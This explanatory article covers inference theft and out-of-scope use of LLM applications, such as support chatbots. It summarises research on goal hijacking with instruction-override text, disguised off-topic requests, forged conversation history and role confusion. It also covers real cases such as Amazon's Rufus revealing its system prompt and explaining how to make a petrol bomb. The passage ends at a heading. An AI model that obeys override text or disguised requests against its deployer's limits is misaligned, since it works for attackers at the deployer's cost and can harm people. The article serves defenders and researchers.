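# Compute theft and unauthorised tasks through jailbroken LLM applications

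## What an attacker gains when an LLM application's restrictions fail

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Most companies that use one rent it from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its own computers and charges for each use. They then build a product on top of it for a set purpose, such as a support chatbot or a translation tool. This product is an LLM application, and the company that builds it and pays the provider is its deployer.

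Running a trained model to produce an answer, called inference, costs money every time, which makes it worth stealing. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells a defence against inference theft, defines it as the unauthorised use of inference that someone else pays for, whether the thief consumes it or resells it. A public chatbot is one target, because it runs on a general-purpose model even though it is deployed for a narrow purpose. An attacker who gets past the restrictions can use the model for other tasks, and sometimes can also use the deployer's tools and accounts.

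### The parts of an LLM application

An online kitchenware shop, for example, might put a support chatbot on its website. The shop writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any customer message, telling it to answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns and to decline everything else. The shop also connects three tools, which are functions that its software can run when the model's output calls for them. They look up an order, open a return and send a confirmation email.

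When a customer asks a shop's LLM application where her parcel is, the shop's server joins the system prompt, the list of tools, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, and sends it to the model provider with the shop's access key. The model may respond with a request to look up an order number. The server runs the lookup, since the model itself has no access to the order database, then adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The model then writes the reply that the customer sees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide this cycle into eight stages and note that the middle ones can repeat. An application that repeats the cycle many times on its own, calling tools as it goes, is an agent.

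The provider bills by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one, and sets one price for tokens going in and another for tokens coming out. If the server calls the model K times to produce one reply, the deployer pays

cost = Σₖ (p_in · n_in,ₖ + p_out · n_out,ₖ), for k = 1 to K,

where n counts the tokens in each call and p is the price per token. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Jailbreak*, a study of how LLM applications slip their limits, paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for a small OpenAI model from 2024. At those prices a parcel question with 1,500 tokens in and 200 out costs about three hundredths of a cent. A programming job with 50,000 tokens in and 10,000 out costs 1.35 cents, some 39 times as much, and the strongest models charge far more per token. Vercel gives an extreme case: about $2 buys a million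 ordinary web requests on its platform, and a single prompt to an agent on a frontier model can also cost $2.

The provider charges the kitchenware shop for messages sent through its application, whoever typed them. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a service usually handles a request: it checks the credentials sent with the request, finds the account they belong to, checks that account's permissions and limits, and records the use against it. Requests from the shop's application carry the shop's key, so the use is recorded against the shop's account even if the person who typed the message has no account.

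### From building abilities to restricting them

The order page in an ordinary web shop can do only what a programmer wrote it to do, so it can look up orders but cannot translate a poem into Portuguese. The programmer worries that the code will do its job wrongly, and strict input checks help. For example, a field for an order number can reject anything that is not a number.

A rented model can already write code, translate and plan, so a shop that builds an application on it has to leave three or four of its abilities usable and shut off the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift in the developer's role from "capability implementer" to "capability restrictor". The chat box has to accept free text, so the shop can't check messages the way it would check a form field. The main means of restriction, the system prompt, is also text and reaches the model in the same stream as the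 customer's messages. Prompt injection exploits this with text that the model takes as an instruction and that overrides what the deployer told it to do. A customer can type it, or an attacker can plant it in a web page or document that the application later reads.

The study gives what remains after restriction a formal name, the capability space of the application. Write M for the model, C for the deployer's constraints, T for the set of tasks that the deployer wants done and A for the possible inputs. For a task t in T, there should be inputs a in A that get it done, so

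P_M((a, t) | C) > 0.

For any task outside T, the probability should be zero, whatever the input.

The second condition is much harder to meet than the first. The deployer has to keep the probability of an unwanted answer at zero for every possible input, in any language, while the attacker needs only one input that raises it. A language model also samples its output from a probability distribution, so a rule in a system prompt can make an unwanted answer rare but not impossible.

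### Two boundaries and three failures

The shop's chatbot has two boundaries, set by different companies. The provider sets the outer one with safety rules that apply to every product built on the model, such as no help with malware or weapons. The deployer sets the inner one, which limits the chatbot to orders, deliveries and returns. A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its safety rules forbid. Out-of-scope use is getting an application to do harmless work that its deployer did not intend. Many writers call both jailbreaks, which obscures whose rules failed. In the slides for their talk at the NDSS security conference, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) mark the outer boundary as the concern of traditional jailbreak research and the inner one as the concern of their own.

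They define three ways for the boundaries to fail:

- A *capability downgrade* makes the application do its own job wrongly without setting off any safety rule. The shop's chatbot approves a return that the shop's policy excludes.
- A *capability upgrade* makes it do a job that belongs to some other kind of application. The chatbot writes a Python program.
- A *capability jailbreak* breaks both boundaries, so that the application will carry out any task, harmful ones included. The chatbot writes a phishing email addressed to the shop's own customers.

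In the study's example of a downgrade, an employee of a cryptocurrency company steals customers' money by wording a transaction so that the company's auditing bot approves it. This attacker wants a wrong verdict, and the computation is incidental. Theft of the model's computation begins with the upgrade, also called out-of-scope use. Formally, an upgrade happens when some input gets one application to complete a task from a second application's set as the second would. A capability jailbreak requires such an input for every task outside the first application's set. The experiments used a looser condition, counting an application as jailbroken once it completed a single malicious task. Upgrades occurred in 144 of the 199 popular applications tested.

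Zhang and colleagues call the upgrade an intermediate state on the way to a full jailbreak, but many attackers need nothing more. Someone who wants free programming help has no use for malware. Training a model to refuse malware doesn't stop it from writing ordinary Python, which is part of what the provider sells, so the application's operator has to block such requests itself. Rednote, a Chinese social media platform, ran into this problem in early 2025, when it rushed out an LLM translation feature for Americans arriving from TikTok. Users soon got the translator to carry out tasks unrelated to translation, and none of that required the underlying model to break a safety rule.

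### What there is to take

Customer data aside, a compromised application offers an attacker four things: paid inference, the model's abilities, the application's tools, and its accounts and identity.

The most obvious gain is inference that someone else pays for. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker can run a business on the stolen model at almost no cost while the deployer pays, and on a public platform the extra traffic can also slow the service for legitimate users. Other attackers want only to harm the deployer. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the two motives separately. Resource hijacking means using the victim's AI resources for the attacker's own purposes, while *Cost Harvesting*, also known as denial of wallet, means driving up usage to hurt the victim financially. The deployer's bill may look the same in both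 cases, though an attacker who wants the output has a reason to stay unnoticed.

Other attackers care less about the price than about what the model can do. A provider may not serve their country or may have closed their account, but they can still reach its model through an application built on it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models perform after a jailbreak, testing 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's Claude models on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%, and the most advanced jailbreaks barely reduced performance. Reasoning suffered more than recall of facts. Stronger models have come out since, and if the pattern holds they lose even less. The experiments covered jailbreaks in the narrow sense, which can be elaborate.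 A harmless out-of-scope request usually needs a less contorted prompt, so it probably reduces performance less. The deployer's choice of model does limit what an attacker gains, since a small, cheap model has little capability to exploit.

Tools matter because the application runs them with its own permissions. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* gives other applications, data sources and code execution as examples, and it includes tools that ordinary users cannot reach directly, such as the shop's email tool. Customers cannot log in to the shop's mail server, but the chatbot sends messages through it, so an attacker who controls the chatbot's output can control the messages it sends.

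The attacker also gains from the shop's name on such an email, because recipients see a sender they know. The attacker's requests reach the provider under the shop's key, so if they break the provider's usage rules, the provider will trace them to the shop first. Okta, which sells sign-in software, lists cost, access and some degree of anonymity as the reasons people buy AI access on the grey market. Okta was describing resold and fraudulently registered accounts, but a hijacked chatbot provides the same cover.

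### Three routes in

An attacker can use the chat window, like any customer, and word messages so that the model ignores its instructions. An attacker can also write a script that calls the application's endpoint, the web address that receives the chat window's messages. Or the attacker can steal the key that identifies the deployer to the provider and bypass the application.

| Route | What has to fail | What the attacker then holds |
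|---|---|---|
| Messages in the chat window | The system prompt, and the safety rules too if the task is harmful | The deployer's chosen model, the chatbot's tools, the deployer's name |
| Scripted calls to the endpoint | Login checks and rate limits, and the system prompt if the server adds one | The same at a script's speed, or any model on offer if the caller can choose |
| Stolen keys | The deployer's safekeeping of the key | Every model and allowance the key opens, but not the chatbot's tools |

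Attackers need a jailbreak or prompt injection only when they go through the chat window, and even there an application with a vague system prompt may answer an off-topic question. A fixed system prompt on the server makes misuse harder. Vercel considers support bots with such a prompt less exposed than AI "playgrounds", public test pages where the caller picks the model and writes the whole prompt. It adds that attackers have learned to get models past system prompts cheaply enough to make resale profitable.

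Attackers do not need to jailbreak an application if its endpoint is unprotected. Techzine, reporting on a large campaign in January 2026, listed chatbot endpoints without login or rate limits among the weaknesses being exploited. Attempts began within hours of an endpoint appearing in the results of internet scanning services. Requiring a login does not prevent all abuse either. Hou and colleagues describe operators who switch accounts when one free allowance runs out, so that every request passes authentication while the total far exceeds the limit for one person. They distinguish this from breaking into someone else's account and from repackaging access for third parties through a relay. A relay is software that takes requests from its own users and passes them on through model access meant for something else. One operator may well do all three.

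Key theft is the best-documented form of this abuse. In 2024 the security company Sysdig found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models in a victim's cloud account and apparently reselling that access. Sysdig estimated that such an attack, if unnoticed, could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. The practice is called LLMjacking, a term that also covers the abuse of model servers left open on the internet. Attackers don't need to jailbreak the model, because they send ordinary requests from a valid account, so better system prompts and safety training don't prevent it. In *Resource Hijacking* (2024), MITRE classes it as an attack on the availability of a service and warns that preventive controls do not easily stop it because it abuses features that work as designed.

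### Where MITRE ATLAS places a jailbreak

Security teams often describe an attack by the ATLAS entries it matches. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups techniques under sixteen tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, from reconnaissance to impact. It lists "LLM Jailbreak" as a technique and rates it "Realized", the highest of three maturity levels, above "Feasible" and "Demonstrated".

MITRE lists three uses for a jailbreak. In Defense Evasion, the attacker gets round the model's guidelines and guardrails to obtain information or harmful content. In Privilege Escalation, the attacker invokes tools or performs actions for their own purposes. In Command and Control, the attacker uses a hijacked agent to direct an operation inside the victim's systems. Privilege Escalation matters most for the theft of tools and computation. The full attack chain against the kitchenware shop would start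 with access through an "AI-Enabled Product or Service", go on to "LLM Prompt Injection" and "LLM Jailbreak", reach the email program through "AI Agent Tool Invocation", and end in "External Harms", the entry for harm beyond the system under attack. MITRE rates tool invocation one level lower, as "Demonstrated".

MITRE's scheme is coarser than Zhang and colleagues' in one way that matters to deployers. Its jailbreak entry covers input that gets a model past its "safety/alignment behaviors and/or guardrails", and a shop's rule against writing code is arguably a guardrail. An incident report that cites the entry may therefore concern a phishing email or a free Python script, and the citation does not show whether the provider's rules or the deployer's failed.

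An attacker with a stolen key goes directly from "Unsecured Credentials" to "AI Model Inference API Access" without meeting a restriction. Business Standard (2026) reports that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of all ATLAS techniques observed in the security company CrowdStrike's latest survey of intrusions. That category covers every way of reaching a model, including both chat windows and stolen keys.

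## How a restricted application is made to do other work

An attacker without a stolen key has to get the application itself to do the work. For example, a visitor might ask the kitchenware shop's chatbot for a Python script that tidies a spreadsheet. The system prompt forbids such work, but no ordinary program checks requests against that rule, so enforcing it is left to the model.

### One stream of text

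The shop's server sends the message to the provider along with the system prompt and the rest of the conversation. The provider marks each part with a role label (system, user, assistant or tool) and turns the whole into a single sequence of tokens. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given everything before it, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. This process can produce a polite refusal or a Python script, and the shop's rule works only to the extent that including it in the sequence makes the refusal more likely.

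The model decides whether to do a task in the same computation that does the task, so what a visitor types in the chat window influences whether it answers or refuses. On a login page, separate code compares the password with a stored record, and nothing a visitor types into the password field changes how that comparison works.

Database programmers once had a similar problem. Their programs inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. They fixed this by sending the command and the data separately. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison wished for the same separation in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, with one input for instructions and another for data, which the model would treat differently. He said he had no idea how feasible this was.

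Providers have since partly addressed this problem. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) describes the main measure, the instruction hierarchy. Providers train the model to give system messages the highest authority and to trust user messages, tool results and retrieved documents less. Commercial models now have this training. However, it only gives them a tendency to follow the hierarchy, and the labels that identify each kind of message are still part of the same input sequence as the text they label.

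*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives evidence of why the labels protect so weakly. The researchers built probes that read, from a model's internal activity, which role the model attributes to a piece of text. The models relied on the style of the text and largely disregarded its label, so text that imitated a trusted role looked the same internally as text that really came from that role. When the researchers planted forged reasoning in user messages and tool results, the models treated it as their own. This attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with almost never without the forged reasoning. The degree of role confusion, measured before the model produced any output, predicted whether the attack would succeed.

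An attacker can exploit the fact that the model reads the deployer's instructions and the user's input as one stream of text. They can override the instructions with a prompt injection, or leave them in place and describe the task so that it seems to be allowed. For example, a user of a shop's customer service chatbot might say they need a spreadsheet script to return a saucepan.

Reframing is hard to stop because the rule limiting the chatbot to customer service is unclear in borderline cases. A genuine customer may write in Portuguese, paste in a list of forty orders or ask how much a partial refund would be, and the shop wants the chatbot to translate, read the list and calculate the refund. The model has to judge which translation and arithmetic belong to customer service, with little to go on except what the customer says.

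### The first override attacks

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) was an early systematic test of overriding an application's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's public examples page and added a short command to the user's text, telling the model to drop its task and print a chosen phrase, an attack they called goal hijacking. With their best settings, it worked 58.6% of the time on the most capable version of GPT-3 they tried. Putting a row of ten punctuation characters between the application's text and the attacker's had raised the rate from 43.6%. A related attack, which made the model reveal the application's prompt, worked 23.6% of the time.

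The attack hijacked the smallest GPT-3 model only 13.8% of the time, far less often than the more capable model. Perez and Ribeiro saw this as a warning that the problem might grow as models improve. A likely reason is that the more capable model was better at following instructions, whoever had written them. The attack got the model to print a harmless phrase 70% of the time and a violent one 49.3% of the time, which is a concern for deployers who want to prevent unauthorised but harmless work. However, GPT-3 came before the instruction hierarchy, and printing a phrase is much simpler than completing a task.

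A year later, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, began by trying the known attacks on ten commercial products. The attacks worked on only three: two general chatbots, which answer questions anyway, and a web-page generator, which put the requested phrase into a snippet of its usual page code.

Some products resisted the attack because they treated the user's text as material to analyse. When the researchers told a product that listed the pros and cons of decisions to disregard its instructions, it rephrased the command and analysed it like any other decision. Other products accepted and displayed text only in a fixed format, or split the work into several steps with a time limit on each, so that a hijacked answer arrived too late to appear on screen.

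The researchers concluded from this that an attack succeeds when the model treats the attacker's text as a question to answer instead of data to process. They used this idea to build a tool called HouYi. It sends the application normal queries and uses a language model to infer from the replies what the hidden instructions are probably about. It then writes a message with an ordinary-looking opening, a passage that makes the application's own task appear finished, and the attacker's request. If the attempt fails, the tool adjusts the message based on the reply.

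HouYi succeeded against 31 of 36 applications. Liu and colleagues tested five goals, with five attempts at each. One goal was to make the application write a sorting program in Python, a clear example of out-of-scope use. Of the 31 applications, 29 wrote it at every attempt, though a few of them were coding tools, for which the request was hardly out of scope. Ten vendors confirmed the flaw, including Notion, whose workspace software had more than 20 million users.

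Of the five applications that resisted, three ran on models specialised for one domain, such as storytelling or customer service, with no general-purpose model behind them to hijack. The fourth passed the model's output through many steps of parsing and reformatting before showing it. The fifth combined a language model with a text-to-speech model, which complicated the attack. The researchers did not attribute the resistance of any of the five to a well-worded prompt.

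### What free use cost in 2023

One of the broken applications was Parea, a free tool that rewrote users' questions so that ChatGPT would answer them better. Liu and colleagues used it to estimate what an attacker could cost a deployer:

90,000 tokens per minute × $0.002 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes = $259.20 a day.

At that rate an attacker could run about 2,160 programming jobs a day of the size priced earlier (50,000 tokens in and 10,000 out). The estimate is a ceiling for one application on one 2023 model. It assumes the attacker keeps the application at full throughput around the clock, and nobody measured such an attack on Parea. The same traffic would cost between $19 and $78 a day on OpenAI's small 2024 model, depending on how much of it was output, and far more than Parea's figure on a frontier model.

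Liu and colleagues also warned of losses running to millions of dollars. By their daily figure, attackers would have to drain all 31 vulnerable applications continuously for about four months to reach the first million. Sysdig's estimate for a single stolen cloud account is almost 180 times Parea's daily loss of $259, so abuse through the chat window did less financial damage. That daily loss would still cost a free product with no revenue about $95,000 a year. Parea's developers acknowledged the flaw and said they were working on it.

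### 199 popular applications

By 2024 anyone could build an LLM application by typing a description into a form, and online stores listed hundreds of thousands of them. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 807,207 from four platforms for their evaluation framework, LLMApp-Eval. Most came from OpenAI's GPT Store, and the rest came from ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Poe, an independent platform that offers other companies' models. A few developers account for much of the catalogue, including one with 8,530 applications.

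The researchers then tested the 50 most popular applications on each platform, 199 in all after one had disappeared.

| Platform | Catalogued | Tested | Open to out-of-scope use | Completed at least one malicious task | Did so with no adversarial rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 576,952 | 50 | 49 | 46 | 0 |
| Coze | 187,115 | 50 | 35 | 47 | 13 |
| AgentBuilder | 22,638 | 49 | 33 or 27 | 47 | 0 |
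| Poe | 20,502 | 50 | 27 or 33 | 38 | 4 |
| All | 807,207 | 199 | 144 (72.36%) | 178 (89.45%) | 17 (8.54%) |

(Zhang and colleagues give 33 for Poe and 27 for AgentBuilder in their text, and the reverse in their table.)

To test for out-of-scope use, researchers sorted applications into 20 categories, such as law, shopping and weather, and collected questions for each. Some were the sample questions that applications show to new users, and a language model generated others. The researchers added ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many seasons a year has. They then gave each application questions from categories other than its own, and a second language model judged whether it had done the task. Three volunteers checked 300 of these verdicts and agreed with 283.

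An application counted as open to out-of-scope use only if it completed tasks from 15 or more categories. Under this strict criterion, a recipe assistant that also wrote code, drafted contracts and did homework would not count if it completed tasks from only 14. All 50 applications from the GPT Store handled more than ten categories. The questions were ordinary, and only the malicious tasks used adversarial wording. The 72.36% is therefore roughly the share of popular applications that would do almost any ordinary task a user asked for.

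It is unclear how many of those 144 had a limit to break, because popular applications usually keep their prompts private. The researchers instead studied 11,176 public prompts, all from AgentBuilder, and found that 43.41% contained no constraint on what the application should do. One travel assistant's prompt consisted of its role and an instruction to be warm and friendly. Much of the out-of-scope use probably happens because nobody wrote a limit into the prompt, and on an app store, whoever built the application may not have wanted one. Writing limits into the prompt does help, though how much varied widely between platforms and models.

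For the malicious tasks, Zhang and colleagues added jailbreak techniques from earlier research and repeated each refused request up to three times. The 17 applications that needed no adversarial rewriting seem to have been jailbroken by their own developers. The researchers suspected that some prompts contained rules such as an order never to refuse a user, and when they put a similar rule into their own applications, it overrode the model's safety training. A deployer who wants a helpful assistant can therefore write a jailbreak into the system prompt by accident.

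Differences in available tools affect the comparison between platforms. Applications in the GPT Store came with web search and image generation switched on, so they could complete weather and image tasks that most Coze and AgentBuilder applications had no means of doing. Only three applications on Coze could report the weather. A criterion that counts task categories will rank a platform with more tools as more exposed, even if its applications enforce their limits equally well. That ranking is fair as a measure of what a thief can gain, because the thief also gets use of the tools.

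Some applications also get tools without their authors noticing. AgentBuilder attached a map service to new applications by default. Of the 258 applications that had it, 117 had no use for it, including one that gave advice on divorce.

The figure of 46 out of 50 understates how well the GPT Store did on malicious tasks. All its applications ran on OpenAI's models, and 60% of them were vulnerable to only one of the attack prompts. When every application shares a model, the provider can fix such a weakness for all of them at once, but an attacker who finds a new one can use it against all of them.

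Twenty-seven applications failed to answer the general-knowledge questions and rarely did other work outside their category. Some had a fixed workflow, like an intelligence test that took every user through the same ten questions. Others accepted or produced only images. A third group checked whether each message was on topic. One Coze application about self-driving tours, for example, replied only to messages that mentioned them. Zhang and colleagues trust the first two arrangements more. The topic check relies on the language model, so an attacker can satisfy it by working the topic into the request.

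The researchers list several limitations. They tested public applications but no internal company tools, though they argue that anything built the same way runs the same risk. They categorised each application by its author's unverified description, and their judge sometimes accepted a written description of a picture as the picture itself. The 50 applications per platform covered between 46.59% and 72.76% of each platform's users, so less popular applications are missing. The catalogue dates from April to September 2024, and providers have since replaced the models behind it.

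### Off-topic questions in disguise

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, removes the doubt about missing limits by giving every application detailed ones. It includes 21 assistants, among them a bank helper, a personnel helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each system prompt lists what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, with rules against prompt injection, a standard reply for off-topic requests and worked examples. The benchmark measures "operational safety", defined as a model's ability to refuse requests outside its set purpose while still helping with those inside it.

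The off-topic requests were 3,351 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each assistant first received them as they stood. The researchers then had a language model rewrite every question to suit the assistant's domain, a step they call prompt laundering. In one example the medical scheduler refused a school exercise on fractions, then solved it when the same numbers appeared as part of a compliance audit of a patient's transaction. Formally, a rewriting T has to satisfy

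Q(T(x)) = Q(x),

where Q(x) is the minimum information in question x that must survive for the answer to stay the same. An automated check found the content intact in 98.55% of cases.

Each model's score combines A, the percentage of on-topic questions it accepted, with R, the average of its refusal rates on plain and on disguised off-topic questions:

score = 2 · A · R / (A + R).

This is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low, so a model that refuses everything or accepts everything scores poorly. Llama-3.3, for instance, accepted 99.62% of on-topic questions but refused only 69.73% of plain off-topic ones and 4.21% of disguised ones. Its R is 36.97, and its score is 53.93.

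The table gives the English results in per cent. The first three families are closed (only the provider can run them), and anyone can download the others. B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of model size.

| Family | Larger model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score | Smaller model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 | 60.05 (3.5 Haiku) |
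| Gemini | 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 | 79.90 (2.5 Flash-Lite) |
| GPT | GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 | 77.07 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Mistral | 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 | 50.47 (8B) |
| Qwen-3 | 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 | 65.10 (30B) |
| GPT-OSS | 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 | 73.33 | 62.63 (20B) |
| Phi-4 | 15B | 95.14 | 83.74 | 27.75 | 70.30 | 48.56 (4B) |
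| Gemma-3 | 27B | 73.71 | 94.22 | 18.21 | 63.78 | 39.53 (12B) |
| Llama-3 | 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 | 23.84 (8B) |

Most of the larger models recognised a plain exam question as off topic, but disguising the question often got it past them. Of all twelve open models tested, large and small, only Mistral's 24B model refused more than half of the disguised questions. It also refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions, which is too many for a shop to accept.

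Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested remain highly unsafe in this sense. That is fair for the open models, but two closed flagships available in 2025 did far better, refusing at least 95% of disguised exam questions. Budget models did worse than these flagships, and a company with thin margins may well run its support chatbot on one. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 7.9% of the plain off-topic questions, though, oddly, it refused 77.96% of the disguised ones.

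The flagships' scores also don't guarantee that they will resist a determined person. Lei and colleagues report that they rewrote one request further and got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside the assistant's remit. They withheld the method. The benchmark automatically rewrites each question once per assistant, whereas a real attacker can keep trying.

Extra reasoning did not reliably help. The researchers ran seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without its thinking mode, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Five sizes scored worse with it, and the 32B model fell from 71.61 to 34.17. The researchers suggest that a chain of reasoning gives the model more room to justify accepting a disguised request. But the 4B and 30B models improved sharply, the 30B to 88.64, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

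Longer system prompts helped models refuse off-topic questions, but the gain on disguised questions depended heavily on the model. The researchers gave five open models a growing share of the same system prompts. Llama-3.3 refused 18.38% of plain off-topic questions with only the first paragraph, 84.64% with six paragraphs and 70.69% with all eight, but it never refused more than 5% of disguised questions. Mistral's 24B model went from refusing 6.76% of disguised questions to 76.60% with the full prompt. The other three started below 3% and ended between 19% and 29%, so they still failed to refuse most disguised questions. A deployer who tests a new prompt only with obviously off-topic questions could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works. Adding a short reminder after the user's message further raised refusals of disguised questions in all five models.

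Getting a restricted application to answer one off-topic question also makes it more likely to answer others. In another experiment, the researchers gave the personnel helper a disguised question that the model was known to accept, then asked other off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% for plain questions and from 68.92% to 2.79% for disguised ones. Mistral's 24B model still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.92% to 29.17%. A plausible explanation is that the model processes the conversation as a single stream, so it may treat its first improper answer as an example of how this assistant behaves.

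Disguising a task makes the answers less accurate. On the bank helper's version of the questions, five models' accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than on the originals. Llama-3.3, for example, fell from 83.5% to 71.3%. Someone who wants free programming help could accept that loss, particularly since a request for a script may need less disguise in a bank's application than an exam question about virology.

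### Live websites and newer models

All the assistants in OffTopicEval ran in a laboratory, where the software around the model worked as intended, but on real websites that software often doesn't. Kaya and colleagues studied 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that let a site owner add a chatbot without writing code. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 by April 2025.

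Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites, kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser and sent it back with each message, without checking whether the visitor had altered it. A visitor could invent earlier turns, including false system messages that carry the deployer's authority. In the researchers' experiments, this made unintended behaviour such as writing code three to eight times as likely. Injected text got the chatbot to do unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when the software broke the boundaries between roles, and in 0% to 25% when the boundaries were intact. Provider training on the instruction hierarchy evidently helps, but a careless plugin removes much of the benefit. Strictly worded system prompts could block this kind of hijacking, but they did little to protect the chatbot's tools.

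Attackers can also place instructions in the website content that a chatbot reads. Fifteen of the plugins could read the website's pages to learn about its products, and they did not distinguish the owner's text from customer reviews. About 13% of the online shops the researchers examined had already exposed their chatbots to such outside text.

The seven WordPress plugins require the site owner to supply an access key and pay the provider directly. When the researchers manually tested 200 randomly chosen websites, 13 chatbots did not work because the owner's OpenAI allowance had run out. Nobody knows whether off-topic use, ordinary customers or an unpaid bill caused this, but some of these owners evidently have little allowance to spare.

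Reframing can make one request touch several rules at once, and the newest models in any of these tests still have trouble with such requests. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models from 2025 and 2026 the rules of 30 invented companies and sent them requests from imaginary customers who were not trying to cheat. The five models tested on requests that touched a single rule made mistakes in 2.42% to 4.15% of cases. When a request touched several rules, such as a question about diabetic lunches to a company that may describe its products but may not give medical advice, the error rate across all nine models was 33.1%, ranging from 15.89% for GPT-5.5 to 49.33% for the worst model.

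A disguised request also involves more than one rule, since one tells the model to help with the topic and another forbids the task. In 1,000 hand-labelled cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and the chatbots got those wrong about three times as often as the rest. The researchers also asked three public city chatbots 30 such questions each, and judged 44 of the 90 answers wrong. These figures do not measure the rate of out-of-scope use, because an error could also mean that the chatbot withheld something the customer should have received.

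## Company chatbots used as free assistants

Since 2024, social media users have posted many screenshots of company chatbots writing code or recipes for free. Screenshots are easy to fake, so better evidence comes from researchers and journalists who tried the chatbots or studied what users did with them. That evidence is strong for Amazon, reasonable for Rednote, disputed for Chipotle and missing for McDonald's.

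| Case | What users obtained | Jailbreak needed? | Who paid | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's shopping assistant, from 2024 | Code, a cover letter, technical explanations, some dangerous advice | Often not | Amazon | Acknowledged a report in 2024 and updated the assistant, but off-topic answers continued in 2026 |
| Rednote's translator, January 2025 | Replies to instructions instead of translations | No | Rednote or its supplier | Restricted the behaviour |
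| Chipotle's Pepper, spring 2026 | Reportedly Python code, then a whole coding tool | None reported | Chipotle or its supplier | Denied it in April, then changed the chatbot by June |
| McDonald's support chatbot, spring 2026 | Nothing established | Not applicable | Nobody, as far as is known | Reportedly investigated and found no evidence |

### Amazon's shopping assistant

Amazon built a chatbot called "Ask about this product" to help shoppers search customer reviews in its app. 404 Media reported in *Amazon's Hidden Chatbot Recommends Nazi Books and Lies About Amazon Working Conditions* that the chatbot would also write a cover letter for a job application, with invented work experience.

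In July 2024 a tweet showed Rufus, an Amazon chatbot, answering questions that had nothing to do with products. *Bad Rufus* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024), a follow-up for Lasso, a company that sells security for AI applications, found that the chatbot would discuss almost anything despite Amazon's limit on topics. It explained how to make a petrol bomb, without any jailbreak technique, and suggested shops for the materials. It blocked some other questions, but answered those too after the researchers extracted its hidden instructions with a few simple questions.

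Amazon was slow to fix the flaw. *Amazon Rufus AI* describes how Tenable, a second security company, got Rufus to explain how teenagers could buy alcohol, set out criminal defence strategies and reveal its system prompt. Tenable reported the flaw on 20 August 2024, and Amazon replied that its own staff had already found it. Amazon updated Rufus while Tenable was still testing, but the flaw remained. A spring 2026 Fast Company article wrongly dated both teams' findings to late 2025, more than a year after they were made.

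On 6 March 2026 a post on X recommended Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, as a way to use Claude for free. The user had asked it a robotics question about touch sensors and received a correct formula. Tom's Hardware tried using Rufus this way for its article *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*. Rufus compared two families of processors at the first attempt, but it stopped partway through an answer about whether the AI bubble would burst, and the site's other attempts failed. One reader objected that comparing processors is a reasonable use of a shopping assistant.

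The trade magazine CIO also reproduced the misuse, as it reported in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). In the posts it examined, the assistant wrote code for the Fibonacci sequence, a standard programming exercise, and gave a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

The recipe may have been within scope, since Amazon advertises the assistant as able to suggest quick meals and answer broad questions, such as what the weather is like in Rome in April. Python code is clearly outside that scope, but the scope is so broad that it is hard to block other requests without also turning away shoppers. Amazon also routes each query to one of several models, including Claude Sonnet and its own Nova, which may be why testers got such uneven results. Amazon pays for the computing whichever model it uses, but a few thousand programming questions would add little to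 the cost of an assistant that more than 250 million customers used in 2025.

Amazon renamed its assistant Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" on 13 May 2026. Shoppers previously had to click an icon to reach the assistant, but the new one appears in the search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

### Rednote's translator

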